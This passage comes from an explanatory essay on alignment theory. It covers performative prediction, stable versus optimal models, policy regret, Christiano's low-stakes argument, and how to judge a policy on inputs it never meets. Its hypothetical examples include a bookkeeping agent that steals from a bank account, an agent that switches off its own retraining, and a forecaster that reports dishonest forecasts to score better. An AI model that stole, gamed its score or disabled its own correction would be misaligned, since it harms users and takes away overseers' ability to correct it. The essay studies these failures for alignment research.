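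Let μ and ε both be 0.2. If the current model has parameter θ, the model that best fits the resulting data has parameter 0.2 + 0.2θ. Retraining from θ = 0, which forecasts 50 per cent for every coin, gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable model at θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

| θ | Forecast of heads when x = +1 | Actual frequency of heads | Average loss |
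|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.1877 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right, but the optimal model has the lower loss. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by nearly seven percentage points, which adds 0.0044 to its loss. But its forecast also pushes the coin further from 50–50, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. The loss due to the coin's randomness falls from 0.1875 to 0.1789, which more than offsets the error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning* (fitting the current data better) from *steering* (moving the data to where the loss is lower). The optimal model would do worse than the stable one on the stable model's data, so its whole advantage comes from steering.

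Retraining would undo that advantage. An analyst who collected data under the optimal model would find that θ = 0.267 fits the data better, with a loss of 0.1789 instead of 0.1833. After the analyst switched, the coin would respond to the new forecast and the loss would rise to 0.1860.

Achieving the lower loss also requires dishonesty. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers an AI system that only makes forecasts and is scored on their accuracy. An honest forecast is a fixed point, in that the forecaster still believes it after accounting for its effect on the outcome. Strictly proper scoring rules, such as squared error, reward honesty when forecasts have no influence. The paper proves that for any such rule there are cases where the best-scoring forecast is not honest, even when exactly one honest forecast exists. Performatively stable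 forecasts, by contrast, are honest. In the coin example, a system seeking the best score would forecast 83.3 per cent while knowing that heads would come up 76.7 per cent of the time.

### When retraining settles down

In the coin example, a stable model exists and retraining finds it, but neither is guaranteed. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the model is a single forecast θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is again the squared difference from the outcome. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so the best fit to the resulting data is always the outcome itself, never the θ that produced it. No stable model exists, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The optimal model is θ = ½, with a loss of ¼.

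The outcome in this example jumps at a threshold, as outcomes often do in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils' chances of graduating change abruptly at the cutoff below which schools give extra help. A rule that gives an AI system access to a bank account after 50 jobs without an error also has a threshold, so a tiny change in the system's policy can completely change its later inputs.

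Training an agent could cycle in the same way. Suppose the designers of the bookkeeping agent train each version from scratch, using only the previous version's logs. The first version logs in to an account and steals, so the second learns to ask instead of logging in. The second version's logs contain many cases of users having to wait, but nothing from inside the account. The third version therefore learns to log in but not what to avoid doing there, and it steals as the first did.

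Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a single stable model, wherever it starts, if ε < γ/β. The three quantities are:

- ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit.
- β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data, or the model, change by one unit.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss. The higher it is, the more steeply the loss rises as a model moves away from the best fit.

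The condition works because it ensures that retraining brings any two models closer together. If two models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their loss curves differ by at most βεd. The curves bend upwards at a rate of at least γ, so their lowest points, which are the two retrained models, are at most βεd/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same stable model from every starting point. In the coin example, the distance to the stable model shrinks by a factor of five each round, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

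Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of the assumptions is dropped. For example, suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. The model θ = 0 is stable. But the loss has no curvature, so a tiny change in the data can move the best fit from one end of the range to the other. If retraining starts anywhere except 0, it alternates between 1 and −1, however weak the feedback is.

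If the feedback is too strong to meet the condition but the data still change continuously with the model, a stable model exists whenever the loss is convex (never curving downwards) and the range of models is closed and bounded. However, it may be hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a game with many strategies. Complexity theorists regard that as strong evidence that no method is fast in every case. The hardness result holds even for squared losses and data that shift in proportion to the model.

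*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can converge despite strong feedback if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. In its example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video. The prediction affects how prominently the platform displays the video, and both prominence and quality affect how long people watch. With a large enough penalty on extreme predictions, retraining converges however strong the platform's influence is. The resulting predictions rank videos correctly by quality, though the predicted watch times may be wrong. The result assumes that quality and the prediction combine in a fairly simple mathematical form, roughly a sum.

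### How far apart can stable and optimal models be?

When the feedback is weak, a stable model is also close to optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model is at most 2Lε/γ from an optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss can change as the data change. Suppose the distance between them is d. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher than the stable model's by at least γd²/2. Deploying the optimal model instead shifts the data by at most εd, which lowers its loss by at most Lεd. When each model is evaluated on the data it produces, the optimal model's loss is no higher than the stable model's, so γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, which gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

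The bound goes to zero as ε does, but it is weak when ε is large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives cases in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. This can happen when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which retraining is certain to converge.

A variant of the coin shows how. The coin now has no bias of its own (μ = 0), ε is raised to 0.8, and θ can range from −0.5 to 0.5. At θ = 0.5, the model is certain of heads when x = +1 and certain of tails when x = −1. It is right 90 per cent of the time, so its loss is 0.10. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, because 90 per cent is a better forecast than 100 per cent for those data. But the weaker forecast makes the coin less lopsided, and the loss rises to 0.154. Each further round also improves the forecast for the data available at the time, but raises the loss once the coin responds.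 The rounds move θ towards 0, where the model correctly forecasts 50 per cent for every coin but has a loss of 0.25, the highest of any model in the range.

### Mixing several models

In the example with no stable model, Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the deployer choose a model at random each time. People respond to whichever model the deployer chooses. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produces.

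An even mix of θ = 0.5 and a value just below it, such as 0.49, is almost stable. The model at 0.5 brings about the outcome 0, with a loss of 0.25, and the model at 0.49 brings about the outcome 1, with a loss of 0.51², or 0.2601, so the average loss is 0.25505. Half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so the best single model on these data is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. The mix falls short of stability by the difference, 0.00505. Moving the lower value closer to 0.5 makes the shortfall arbitrarily small but never zero, because at 0.5 the two models would be the same and all the outcomes would be 0.

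Their main theorem generalises this without requiring the data to change continuously. It draws on online learning, in which an algorithm chooses a model each round, then sees the data and incurs a loss. The algorithm's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best single model on the same data. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret per round tends to zero. Many standard algorithms are no-regret even if an opponent picks the data after seeing the model, so they are also no-regret if the data merely respond to the model. An even mixture of all the models the algorithm has used is then nearly stable, with an expected shortfall of at most the average regret.

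One such algorithm retrains on *all* the data so far instead of only the latest. In the threshold example, starting from 0, this gives 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and so on. Half the later models are at 1/2 and the other half approach it from below, much like the even mix above. Keeping old data helps here, just as it does when designers let X grow.

In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo also give a direct argument that nearly stable mixtures exist. They use a game in which one player picks a mixture and the other picks a rival model to compare with it. If the first player knew the rival, they could deploy the same model and tie. The minimax theorem implies that when the loss is convex, the first player can do almost as well without knowing the rival. The paper also connects mixtures with the older theory by showing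 that when εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the models in a mixture that meets a slightly stricter condition gives a single model that is nearly stable.

These results require a convex loss. The paper gives a non-convex loss, lowest for models *far* from the data, for which every mixture misses stability by at least ¼. The losses of large neural networks are generally not convex in their parameters, so neither the convergence condition nor the results on mixtures applies directly to language models.

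### Is a stable policy a well-behaved one?

To apply these ideas to alignment, let the loss be 1 when a policy misbehaves on an input and 0 when it doesn't. The performative risk is then the share of a policy's own inputs on which it misbehaves. A practically aligned policy has a risk of zero, the lowest possible, so it is both stable and optimal.

A stable policy isn't necessarily aligned on the inputs it encounters. Stability means only that no other available policy does better on those inputs, and all of them might do badly. Language models that train on their own output are an extreme case. In Hardt's analysis, a share λ of each round's training data comes from the latest model and the rest from a fixed source, such as human writing. With unlimited data and perfect training, each round multiplies the model's distance from the source by λ. If λ is 0.9, about 35 per cent of the original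 distance remains after 10 rounds and 0.5 per cent after 50. If λ is 1, the model never changes, so every model is stable, including one that recommends theft.

When λ is below 1, a source of correction that doesn't depend on the model prevents failure. Alignment may have an advantage here over performative prediction, where the right answer can change when the model does. An agent's behaviour also changes the situations it faces, but whether it is wrong to steal from the account doesn't depend on which policy gained access to it. DAgger uses the same advantage, since the learner determines the situations but the teacher's answer to any given situation stays the same.

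A policy that refuses every job never misbehaves and so has zero risk, but nobody would deploy it, so designers also penalise slow work and unnecessary questions. With these penalties in the loss, P may no longer be stable, because another policy could ask the same question in fewer words. A policy that occasionally steals could be stable if stealing saves enough time. Stability under the loss that designers actually use is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for practical alignment.

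The guarantee for mixtures also concerns only the average loss, so a mixture can be stable even if one of its members does something catastrophic, as long as that member runs rarely enough. Designers also have to deploy models to discover how people respond to them. Farina and Perdomo's more efficient method greatly reduces the number of deployments, but the number still grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. That may be acceptable for a credit model with a few dozen parameters, but not for an agent that could empty bank accounts in one of those deployments.

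The original theory also assumes that the environment has no memory, so a given model always produces the same data, whichever models were deployed before it. Agents' environments do have memory. The company remembers the 50 good jobs, and an agent may keep the access it has been given. Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to data that depend on the entire history of deployed models, but the theorem still compares those models with a single alternative on the data the deployed models produced. Policy regret instead evaluates the alternative on the data it would have produced in their place.

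In the coin example, the optimal model had a lower loss than the stable one because of the data it brought about. Optimality counts this effect in a model's favour, while stability does not. But even optimality cannot distinguish P from Q, because both have zero risk.

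## Can a policy look faultless on its own inputs and still be the wrong choice?

A booking agent that promises the last seat on a flight to two customers has to disappoint one of them. The agent may look faultless if we compare its next message only with others it could have sent then, because none of them would have kept both promises. But a more careful policy would not have promised the seat twice, so it would never have faced that input. A performatively stable model can have the same problem. It is optimal for the data that results from its own deployment, but another model might have produced better data.

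Online learning has two measures of regret that treat such cases differently. Standard regret, used in the results on mixtures of models, compares a learner with its alternatives on the inputs that occurred. Policy regret instead evaluates each alternative on the inputs that would have occurred under it.

### Two formulas for regret

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines both measures for a learner that takes an action X_t in each round t from 1 to T and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. The loss f_t(X_1, …, X_t) can depend on every action so far, because the environment may respond to them. The simplest alternatives to compare the learner with are constant ones, which take the same action y in every round.

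Standard regret = the maximum over y of the expected value of Σ [f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, X_t) − f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y)]

Policy regret = the expected value of Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t), minus the minimum over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

The first formula replaces only the current action with y and leaves the history unchanged. It scores playing y in every round as if the environment were still responding to the learner's actual actions, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out could never happen. The second formula replaces every action in the history with y, so the environment responds to y. The formulas agree if past actions don't affect later losses.

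A learner can keep its standard regret low by making the alternatives score badly. Suppose that after a certain action, every action in the next round has a loss of 1. A learner that always takes this action loses 1 in every round after the first. Every alternative scored on the same history also loses 1 in those rounds, so the learner's standard regret stops growing.

So a policy with no standard regret, like a performatively stable one, could misbehave in every round, as long as its own actions have left no better option. If the loss also includes delays or poor results, even a practically aligned policy can have high policy regret.

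### A hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player 0. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

Suppose a learner plays 100 rounds against an opponent who uses tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. A learner that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, a total of 104. The opponent has cooperated once and defected 99 times, and against those moves constant cooperation would have earned 3. The learner's standard regret is therefore zero. But if the learner had cooperated throughout, the opponent would have done the same, and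 the learner would have earned 300, so its policy regret is 196.

| Policy | Earned | Best constant action against the moves that occurred | Standard regret | Best constant action if the opponent responds | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always defect | 104 | defect, 104 | 0 | cooperate, 300 | 196 |
| always cooperate | 300 | defect, 500 | 200 | cooperate, 300 | 0 |

Standard regret is thus lower for the policy that earns about a third as much. De Farias and Megiddo's *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* uses this game to criticise algorithms that minimise standard regret. Such an algorithm learns to always defect because it doesn't account for how its own cooperation affects the opponent's.

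Policy regret also depends on which alternatives we allow. Cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last would have earned 302, so constant cooperation has a policy regret of 2 when compared with all possible sequences of moves.

### When can a learner keep policy regret low?

No-regret algorithms have *sublinear* regret, meaning that their average regret per round tends to zero. A bandit algorithm observes only the loss of the action it took. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every environment that responds to its actions.

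The proof uses an environment in which the first action determines every later loss. Let y be an action that the learner takes first with probability p > 0. The loss is 0 in the first round. In every later round, it is 1 if the first action was y and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is therefore p(T − 1), whereas always taking any other action would have given a loss of 0. If there are only two actions, the learner must take one of them first with probability at least ½, so its expected loss is at least (T − 1)/2 in some environment of this kind. More feedback wouldn't help, because the only decision that matters comes before any feedback. The learner's standard regret is zero, since all actions have the same loss within each round.

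The result changes if the environment forgets. Suppose the loss depends only on the current action and the previous m. Arora, Dekel and Tewari take any algorithm with low standard regret and make it repeat each action it chooses for a batch of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m. At the end of the batch, the algorithm receives only the average loss. The bound on policy regret has three parts:

- After the first m rounds of a batch, the environment remembers only the action now being repeated, so the losses are those that constant play would have brought. The first m rounds can be misleading by at most 1 each. With T/τ batches, that adds at most Tm/τ.
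- The algorithm treats each batch as one round. If its standard regret over J rounds is at most R(J), this adds at most τR(T/τ).
- An unfinished batch at the end adds at most τ.

If R(J) grows in proportion to J^q, with q between 0 and 1, the first two parts balance when τ is of order T^((1−q)/(2−q)), and the total is then of order T^(1/(2−q)). In the common case q = ½, regret of order T^(1/2) becomes policy regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the batches are 100 rounds long and the bound rises from 1,000 to 10,000, or from 0.001 to 0.01 per round.

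Batching rounds is effective against tit-for-tat because tit-for-tat remembers only one move. In batches of ten rounds, cooperating throughout earns an average of between 2.7 and 3 per round, depending on the previous batch, while defecting throughout earns between 1 and 1.4. An algorithm that learns from these averages can learn to cooperate, even though defecting earns more in any single round.

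De Farias and Megiddo take a similar approach. Their learner follows a strategy for longer each time it selects it, and judges the strategy only by what it actually earned. They require the opponent to be *flexible*, meaning that a strategy's long-run average reward doesn't depend on what happened before the learner adopted it. The bookkeeping company that permanently rules out an agent after one early slip isn't flexible.

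### Can the two measures conflict?

A learner with low policy regret can still have high standard regret, even though policy regret takes more into account. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that in some environments, every sequence of actions with sublinear regret of one kind has linear regret of the other.

A game from the same paper shows why. In each round, the learner chooses action a or b. If its previous action was a, then a earns ¾ and b earns 1. If its previous action was b, neither earns anything. The first round is scored as if the previous action had been a.

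Over 100 rounds, always choosing a earns 75, and always choosing b earns only 1. Always choosing a has no policy regret, but its standard regret is 25, because on its own history b would have earned 1 in every round. A learner that alternates, starting with b, earns 50. It has no standard regret, because it chooses b in every round where either action would earn anything, but its policy regret is 25. More generally, a learner with low standard regret must almost never choose a twice in a row. Neither action then earns anything in about half the rounds or more, so the learner earns at most about ½ per round, instead of the ¾ from always choosing a.

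Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that such conflicts may be rare in practice, where opponents usually pursue their own interests. They prove that two players can each have sublinear regret of both kinds if they use *stable* no-regret algorithms. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last few moves barely changes what it does next, so replaying the opponent's moves is nearly the same as letting the opponent respond. Tit-for-tat isn't stable, because one defection completely changes its next move.

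Low regret of both kinds doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two players who minimise standard regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round, while two who play tit-for-tat earn 0.6 each. Liu and colleagues object that the earlier theory compares learners only with constant actions and applies only when opponents hardly respond to recent moves. Their measure, repeated policy regret, also compares learners with strategies that respond to the history of play. Two tit-for-tat players have sublinear regret by this measure, although their standard regret is linear.

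The wider comparison needs stricter conditions on memory. Even an opponent who looks back only one round can respond to a single defection by defecting forever. For example, if the opponent defects whenever either player defected in the previous round, each of its defections triggers the next. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of earlier events fades exponentially, however the players behave in between.

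### Learning when much of the situation is hidden

The games so far are much simpler than most environments in which people deploy AI agents. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) studies a learner that sees only part of a changing situation and faces an opponent who adapts to its recent policies. The learner plays T episodes of several steps each. Policy regret compares its total reward with what the best fixed policy would have earned if the opponent had been responding to that policy instead.

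Arora's algorithm keeps a set of models of the environment and opponent that fit the data so far. It picks the policy with the highest predicted reward under any of these models, then uses it for a number of episodes. It discards data from the first few episodes, when the opponent is still adjusting, and drops the policy early if later data contradict the model used to choose it. Its policy regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors and problem-dependent constants. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on the √T rate in general.

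This is better than T^(2/3) because the environment and the opponent's way of responding are fixed, so the learner can model them, whereas the 2012 result allows losses to change arbitrarily over time. The result also requires that the opponent forget old policies or give them less and less weight, that it respond smoothly to changes in policy, and that the observations reveal enough about the hidden situation. It limits only the number of episodes, and finding the best policy in such a game can be computationally intractable even when the model is known.

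### Christiano's low-stakes argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that under certain conditions it is enough to train a system on the decisions that arise, without anticipating difficult ones. His main condition is that the stakes are low, meaning that a few decisions cannot matter much. If the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but designers can retrain it on the new inputs before the losses become serious.

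Let y[t] be the system's output at step t, and y*[t] the output an aligned model would have given there. Christiano defines U[t](y) as the expected utility, given the system's actual outputs before step t, if it outputs y at step t *and then behaves in an aligned way at every later step*.

This definition lets him divide the total shortfall among individual decisions. U[1](y*[1]) is the utility of aligned behaviour throughout, and U[T](y[T]) is the utility actually obtained. For each step in between, U[t+1](y*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t]), because both describe a system that follows its actual outputs up to step t and is aligned afterwards. When we add up the differences, the intermediate terms cancel:

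U[1](y*[1]) − U[T](y[T]) = Σ (U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]))

Each term charges a decision for its effect on later inputs as well as its immediate result. We can see this in the prisoner's dilemma by letting constant cooperation stand in for aligned behaviour and applying the formula to the learner that always defects:

| Round | Immediate gain from defecting | Loss in the next round if the learner then cooperates | Charge |
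|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| each of 2 to 99 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | none | −1 |

The charges add up to 1 + 98 × 2 − 1 = 196, which equals the policy regret. Standard regret would have counted only the immediate gains. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of decomposition the performance difference lemma.

Christiano's target is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of an aligned model's, so the shortfall can be at most a constant times ρk√T. Here ρ is the largest difference a single output can make to U[t], k is the number of steps before training on a decision can affect later ones, and T is the number of decisions. Suppose a decision can cost at most £1, the delay is 100 decisions and the constant is 1. Over a million decisions, the permitted shortfall is 1 × 100 × 1,000 = £100,000, or 10p per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is £1 million, or 1p per decision.

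If designers could calculate U[t], they could reach this target with *stochastic gradient descent*, the usual method for training neural networks, which makes repeated small changes to a model to reduce its loss. For convex losses and a delay of one step, the method's standard regret is at most of order ρ√T. Standard regret is enough here because U[t] already includes each decision's effect on later inputs.

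The target is weaker than practical alignment in one respect, because it allows misbehaviour on encountered inputs if the total harm is small. Christiano accepts that nobody can calculate the true U[t], because the effects of a decision may take years to appear. He settles for a model that does as well in expectation as an aligned one, given what people can know at the time. Designers still have to find a good objective, since a poor one could lead to disaster through thousands of small changes, none of which people understand.

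### When one decision is irreversible

The impossibility proof for policy regret doesn't contradict Christiano's argument, because the proof uses an environment with very high stakes. The first action there can change the total loss by T − 1, so ρ is T − 1 and the bound exceeds the largest possible total loss. But if losses lie between 0 and 1 and the environment remembers only m actions, one decision can affect at most m + 1 losses when a constant policy follows it. Low stakes therefore limit the effect of a single decision in Christiano's argument, much as limited memory does in the theorems.

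The bookkeeping agent's second input fails the test. If the company's account holds £1 million and the agent can transfer all of it at once, ρ is at least £1 million. With the same delay and a million decisions, the permitted shortfall is £100 billion.

Other irreversible decisions may hardly affect ρ. Suppose an agent switches off its own retraining. U[t] is calculated as if behaviour will be aligned from the next step on, so the decision may look almost harmless. But the agent keeps making the same small mistakes, and the total loss from them grows in proportion to T instead of √T. Christiano's low-stakes condition excludes this case separately, by requiring that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources.

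He doesn't claim that the real world meets these conditions. He divides alignment into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes, and works on the low-stakes problem first because it is easier to define and solving it would be real progress. This division is reasonable, but it leaves out the dangerous inputs for which Carlsmith requires safe behaviour every time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) has the same limit. Its argument that a system is safe to deploy relies on continued training to keep the error rate steady, which doesn't work when a few bad actions could be unacceptable. The paper suggests that similar techniques might work if applied to candidate actions, before the system carries them out.

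Another option is to let the agent ask for help. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that knows nothing in advance can't tell which is which. Some earlier work measured regret only on the states the agent reached, so it counted an agent stuck in Hell as successful, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but may reach different states.

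Their agent asks the mentor what to do unless the mentor has already recommended the action it is about to take in a similar enough situation. Its regret and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, provided that what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. The number of questions can still be large, because the bound on it grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Over a million steps, ignoring other factors, the bound is about 32,000 questions for n = 1 and more than 530,000 for n = 10.

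*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies learning without a mentor when mistakes can do irreparable harm. It gives a cautious algorithm with sublinear regret for any fixed distribution of inputs, but an agent whose decisions change its later inputs doesn't face a fixed distribution.

### When the loss isn't convex

Even with low stakes, the √T bound for gradient descent requires convex losses, which neural networks generally don't have. Gradient descent could settle on a model that is worse than the best one by a constant amount per decision, and the total shortfall would then grow in proportion to T.

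Christiano replies that failures of optimisation should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, so the relevant comparison is with the best model that training can find instead of the best that exists. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method already needs an explanation of why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one of similar ability, which is essentially what the bound requires. He considers the experiments he knows of broadly consistent with such a bound, and says he would revise his view if he saw new evidence against it.

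Another gap is that regret bounds usually compare a learner with one fixed alternative, while Christiano's aligned model improves as the real one does. He expects similar methods to work when the alternative changes. He would also accept a comparison with the single most capable aligned model at the end of training, though he thinks that would be harder to achieve.

These replies make a √T shortfall plausible for neural networks but don't prove it. Much depends on whether training finds aligned models as easily as unaligned ones. If an unaligned model is easier to find and scores nearly as well on the decisions that arise, gradient descent may settle on it, and more training on those decisions might not remove the remaining difference in score.

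## Which inputs that only a different policy would have met should count?

Policy regret considers inputs that a learner never met only to work out how well another policy would have done, not how the learner's own policy would have behaved on them. P would steal if it were inside the bank account, but it never gets inside, whereas Q does get inside. The inside of the account is therefore a *counterfactual input* for P, meaning one that P doesn't meet but another policy in its place would have met. There are at least five views on whether P's rule for that input should count against it.

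| Which counterfactual inputs count? | Does P pass? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Every physically possible input | No |
| Those that a small change or accident would bring about | No, if getting into the account takes only a small change |
| Those in a reference set shared by all systems | No, if the set includes the inside of the account |
| It depends on how the policy avoided them | It depends on why P asks |

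### None of them

If no counterfactual input counts, P passes because it never takes any money. The best argument for this view is that P's rule for acting inside the account affects nobody. Let P* be a policy that also asks, but would behave well inside the account. In the original example, nobody could tell P and P* apart by working with them. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, call two strategies equivalent if every player gets the same payoff from both, whatever the other players do. They note that equivalent strategies arise when a player's earlier action rules out a later decision, as P's asking does.

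Some game theorists have also argued for asking less of players at points they never reach. Van Damme's *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (1991) describes a proposal by Philip Reny that players need to choose well only at points their own strategy doesn't rule out. One motive for such proposals is that if a player can reach a point only by making an irrational move, it seems odd to assume that the player will be perfectly rational from then on. Similarly, an agent that has logged in by itself has already broken P's first rule, so we might doubt that it would follow the second.

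The argument also has a moral version. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, imagines a man who left Germany for Argentina on business in 1930 and led a quiet, harmless life there. If he had stayed, he might have become an officer in a concentration camp. We don't hold him guilty of what he would have done, because, as Nagel writes, "We judge people for what they actually do or fail to do". Nagel calls this luck in one's circumstances. He finds it paradoxical that such luck affects guilt, since the man didn't control what would happen in Germany, but thinks our moral attitudes would be unrecognisable if it didn't.

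However, Nagel separates blaming a person from judging that something is good or bad to have around, and a company choosing an agent is mainly making the second kind of judgment. A government that somehow knew what the emigrant would have done could refuse to put him in charge of a prison without blaming him for anything. Nagel also observes that people judge more than actual conduct, since they condemn an envious person for being envious even if that person congratulates rivals warmly and does nothing to spoil their success.

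The main objection to ignoring counterfactual inputs is that environments change. After the software update that starts every job inside the account, P and P* are no longer equivalent. P didn't break its own rules to get there, so we have no reason to doubt that it will steal. Defenders can reply that P now fails on an input it encounters, so the company should evaluate it again. This reply is consistent, but it helps only if someone realises that the update matters and tests P before the next job. A company that has seen only P's clean record has little reason to run that test.

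### Every physically possible input

Under full alignment, P fails whatever software the company uses. This view is attractive because it judges the system itself, apart from its circumstances. Philosophers have discussed the same distinction in connection with dispositions, such as a glass's fragility. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) rejects the simple definition of a fragile glass as one that would break if someone struck it, and credits the refutation to C. B. Martin, who published it in 1994. A disposition is *finkish* if it would vanish as soon as someone tested it.

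Lewis imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. He does nothing to it, but if anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that stops it breaking. The glass would therefore not break if struck, but Lewis concludes that it is still fragile because it is physically identical to other glasses from the same production line, which are fragile. He assumes that dispositions are intrinsic, so that two identical things under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions.

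Martin's own example is a device attached to an electrical wire. In one version, the wire is live, but the device makes it go dead as soon as a conductor touches it. Lewis points out that a fast circuit-breaker does much the same. An electrician can truthfully say that the wire is live and that the house is safe. Similarly, suppose a monitor freezes the company's bank account whenever P starts a transfer. The money is safe, although P is still disposed to steal it. Full alignment is a standard for P itself, while practical alignment is closer to a standard for P in its environment. Someone who plans to use the wire in another house needs to know that it is live, and developers need to know what a model is disposed to do because they deploy the same model in many environments.

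This standard treats very different systems alike. Suppose a policy behaves well inside the account unless the screen shows one particular 40-digit number. If the screen shows a random 40-digit number on each job, the chance of seeing that one on a given job is about 1 in 10^40. Neither this policy nor P, which would steal on every visit, is fully aligned, so the standard doesn't help a company choose between them.

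Improbable inputs don't always stay improbable. An attacker who discovered the number could put it on the screen, and its rarity among random numbers would then be irrelevant. That is a good reason to worry about the number, but it applies only to inputs that somebody could plausibly bring about, and not every physically possible input is like that. This suggests counting inputs according to what it would take for the system to meet them.

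### Inputs that a small slip would bring about

A compromise is to count an input if a slightly different policy, or a small accident, would have led to it. Game theorists developed a precise version of this idea to deal with threats that nobody ever has to carry out.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose a newcomer is deciding whether to open a shop in a town where an established rival threatens a price war.

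| What happens | Newcomer's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The newcomer stays out | 1 | 2 |
| The newcomer opens, and the rival keeps its prices | 2 | 1 |
| The newcomer opens, and the rival starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

If the newcomer believes the threat, its best choice is to stay out. The rival loses nothing by planning a price war, because it never has to fight one. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the threat isn't credible, because if the newcomer did open, a price war would leave the rival with 0 instead of 1.

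Reinhard Selten's remedy, known as *trembling-hand equilibrium*, is to suppose that players occasionally make random mistakes. Every possible move then has some probability, so every part of the game can be reached and every decision matters. If the newcomer opens by accident with probability ε, planning a price war costs the rival ε on average, which is tiny but enough to make keeping prices the better plan. The newcomer can predict this, so it opens. Selten keeps only the equilibria that are limits of equilibria with mistakes, as the mistakes become ever rarer.

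Selten had already proposed a simpler test in 1965, which requires strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that is a complete game in itself. He called for a stricter test in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), because the earlier one left some problems with unreached parts. Suppose the newcomer could open either of two shops, with the same payoffs, and the rival couldn't tell which one had opened. The rival's decision would then not begin a complete game in itself, so the simpler test would allow the price-war threat. The stricter test would still rule it out, because it takes random mistakes into account. AI agents often have to act without knowing exactly how their situation came about, so the stricter test suits them better.

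To apply Selten's idea to the bookkeeping example, suppose a theft costs the company £10,000. If P accidentally logs in once in 1,000 jobs, its plan to steal costs an average of £10 per job. Any positive rate of accidents makes the plan worse than behaving well, so P fails.

Q also fails. Selten treats each decision as if a separate agent made it, and each agent has to allow for the others' mistakes. Once Q is inside the account, it might steal by mistake. The user is equally happy to look up the figures, so asking avoids that risk without making the user worse off. Only P* passes, because it asks and would also behave well inside the account.

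Whether P passes depends on whether mistakes can happen at each step. Van Damme also discusses a version in which players make mistakes only when they choose a whole plan, and plans don't include what to do after departing from them. The plan under both P and P* is to ask, so they count as the same plan in that version and both pass.

### How small is small?

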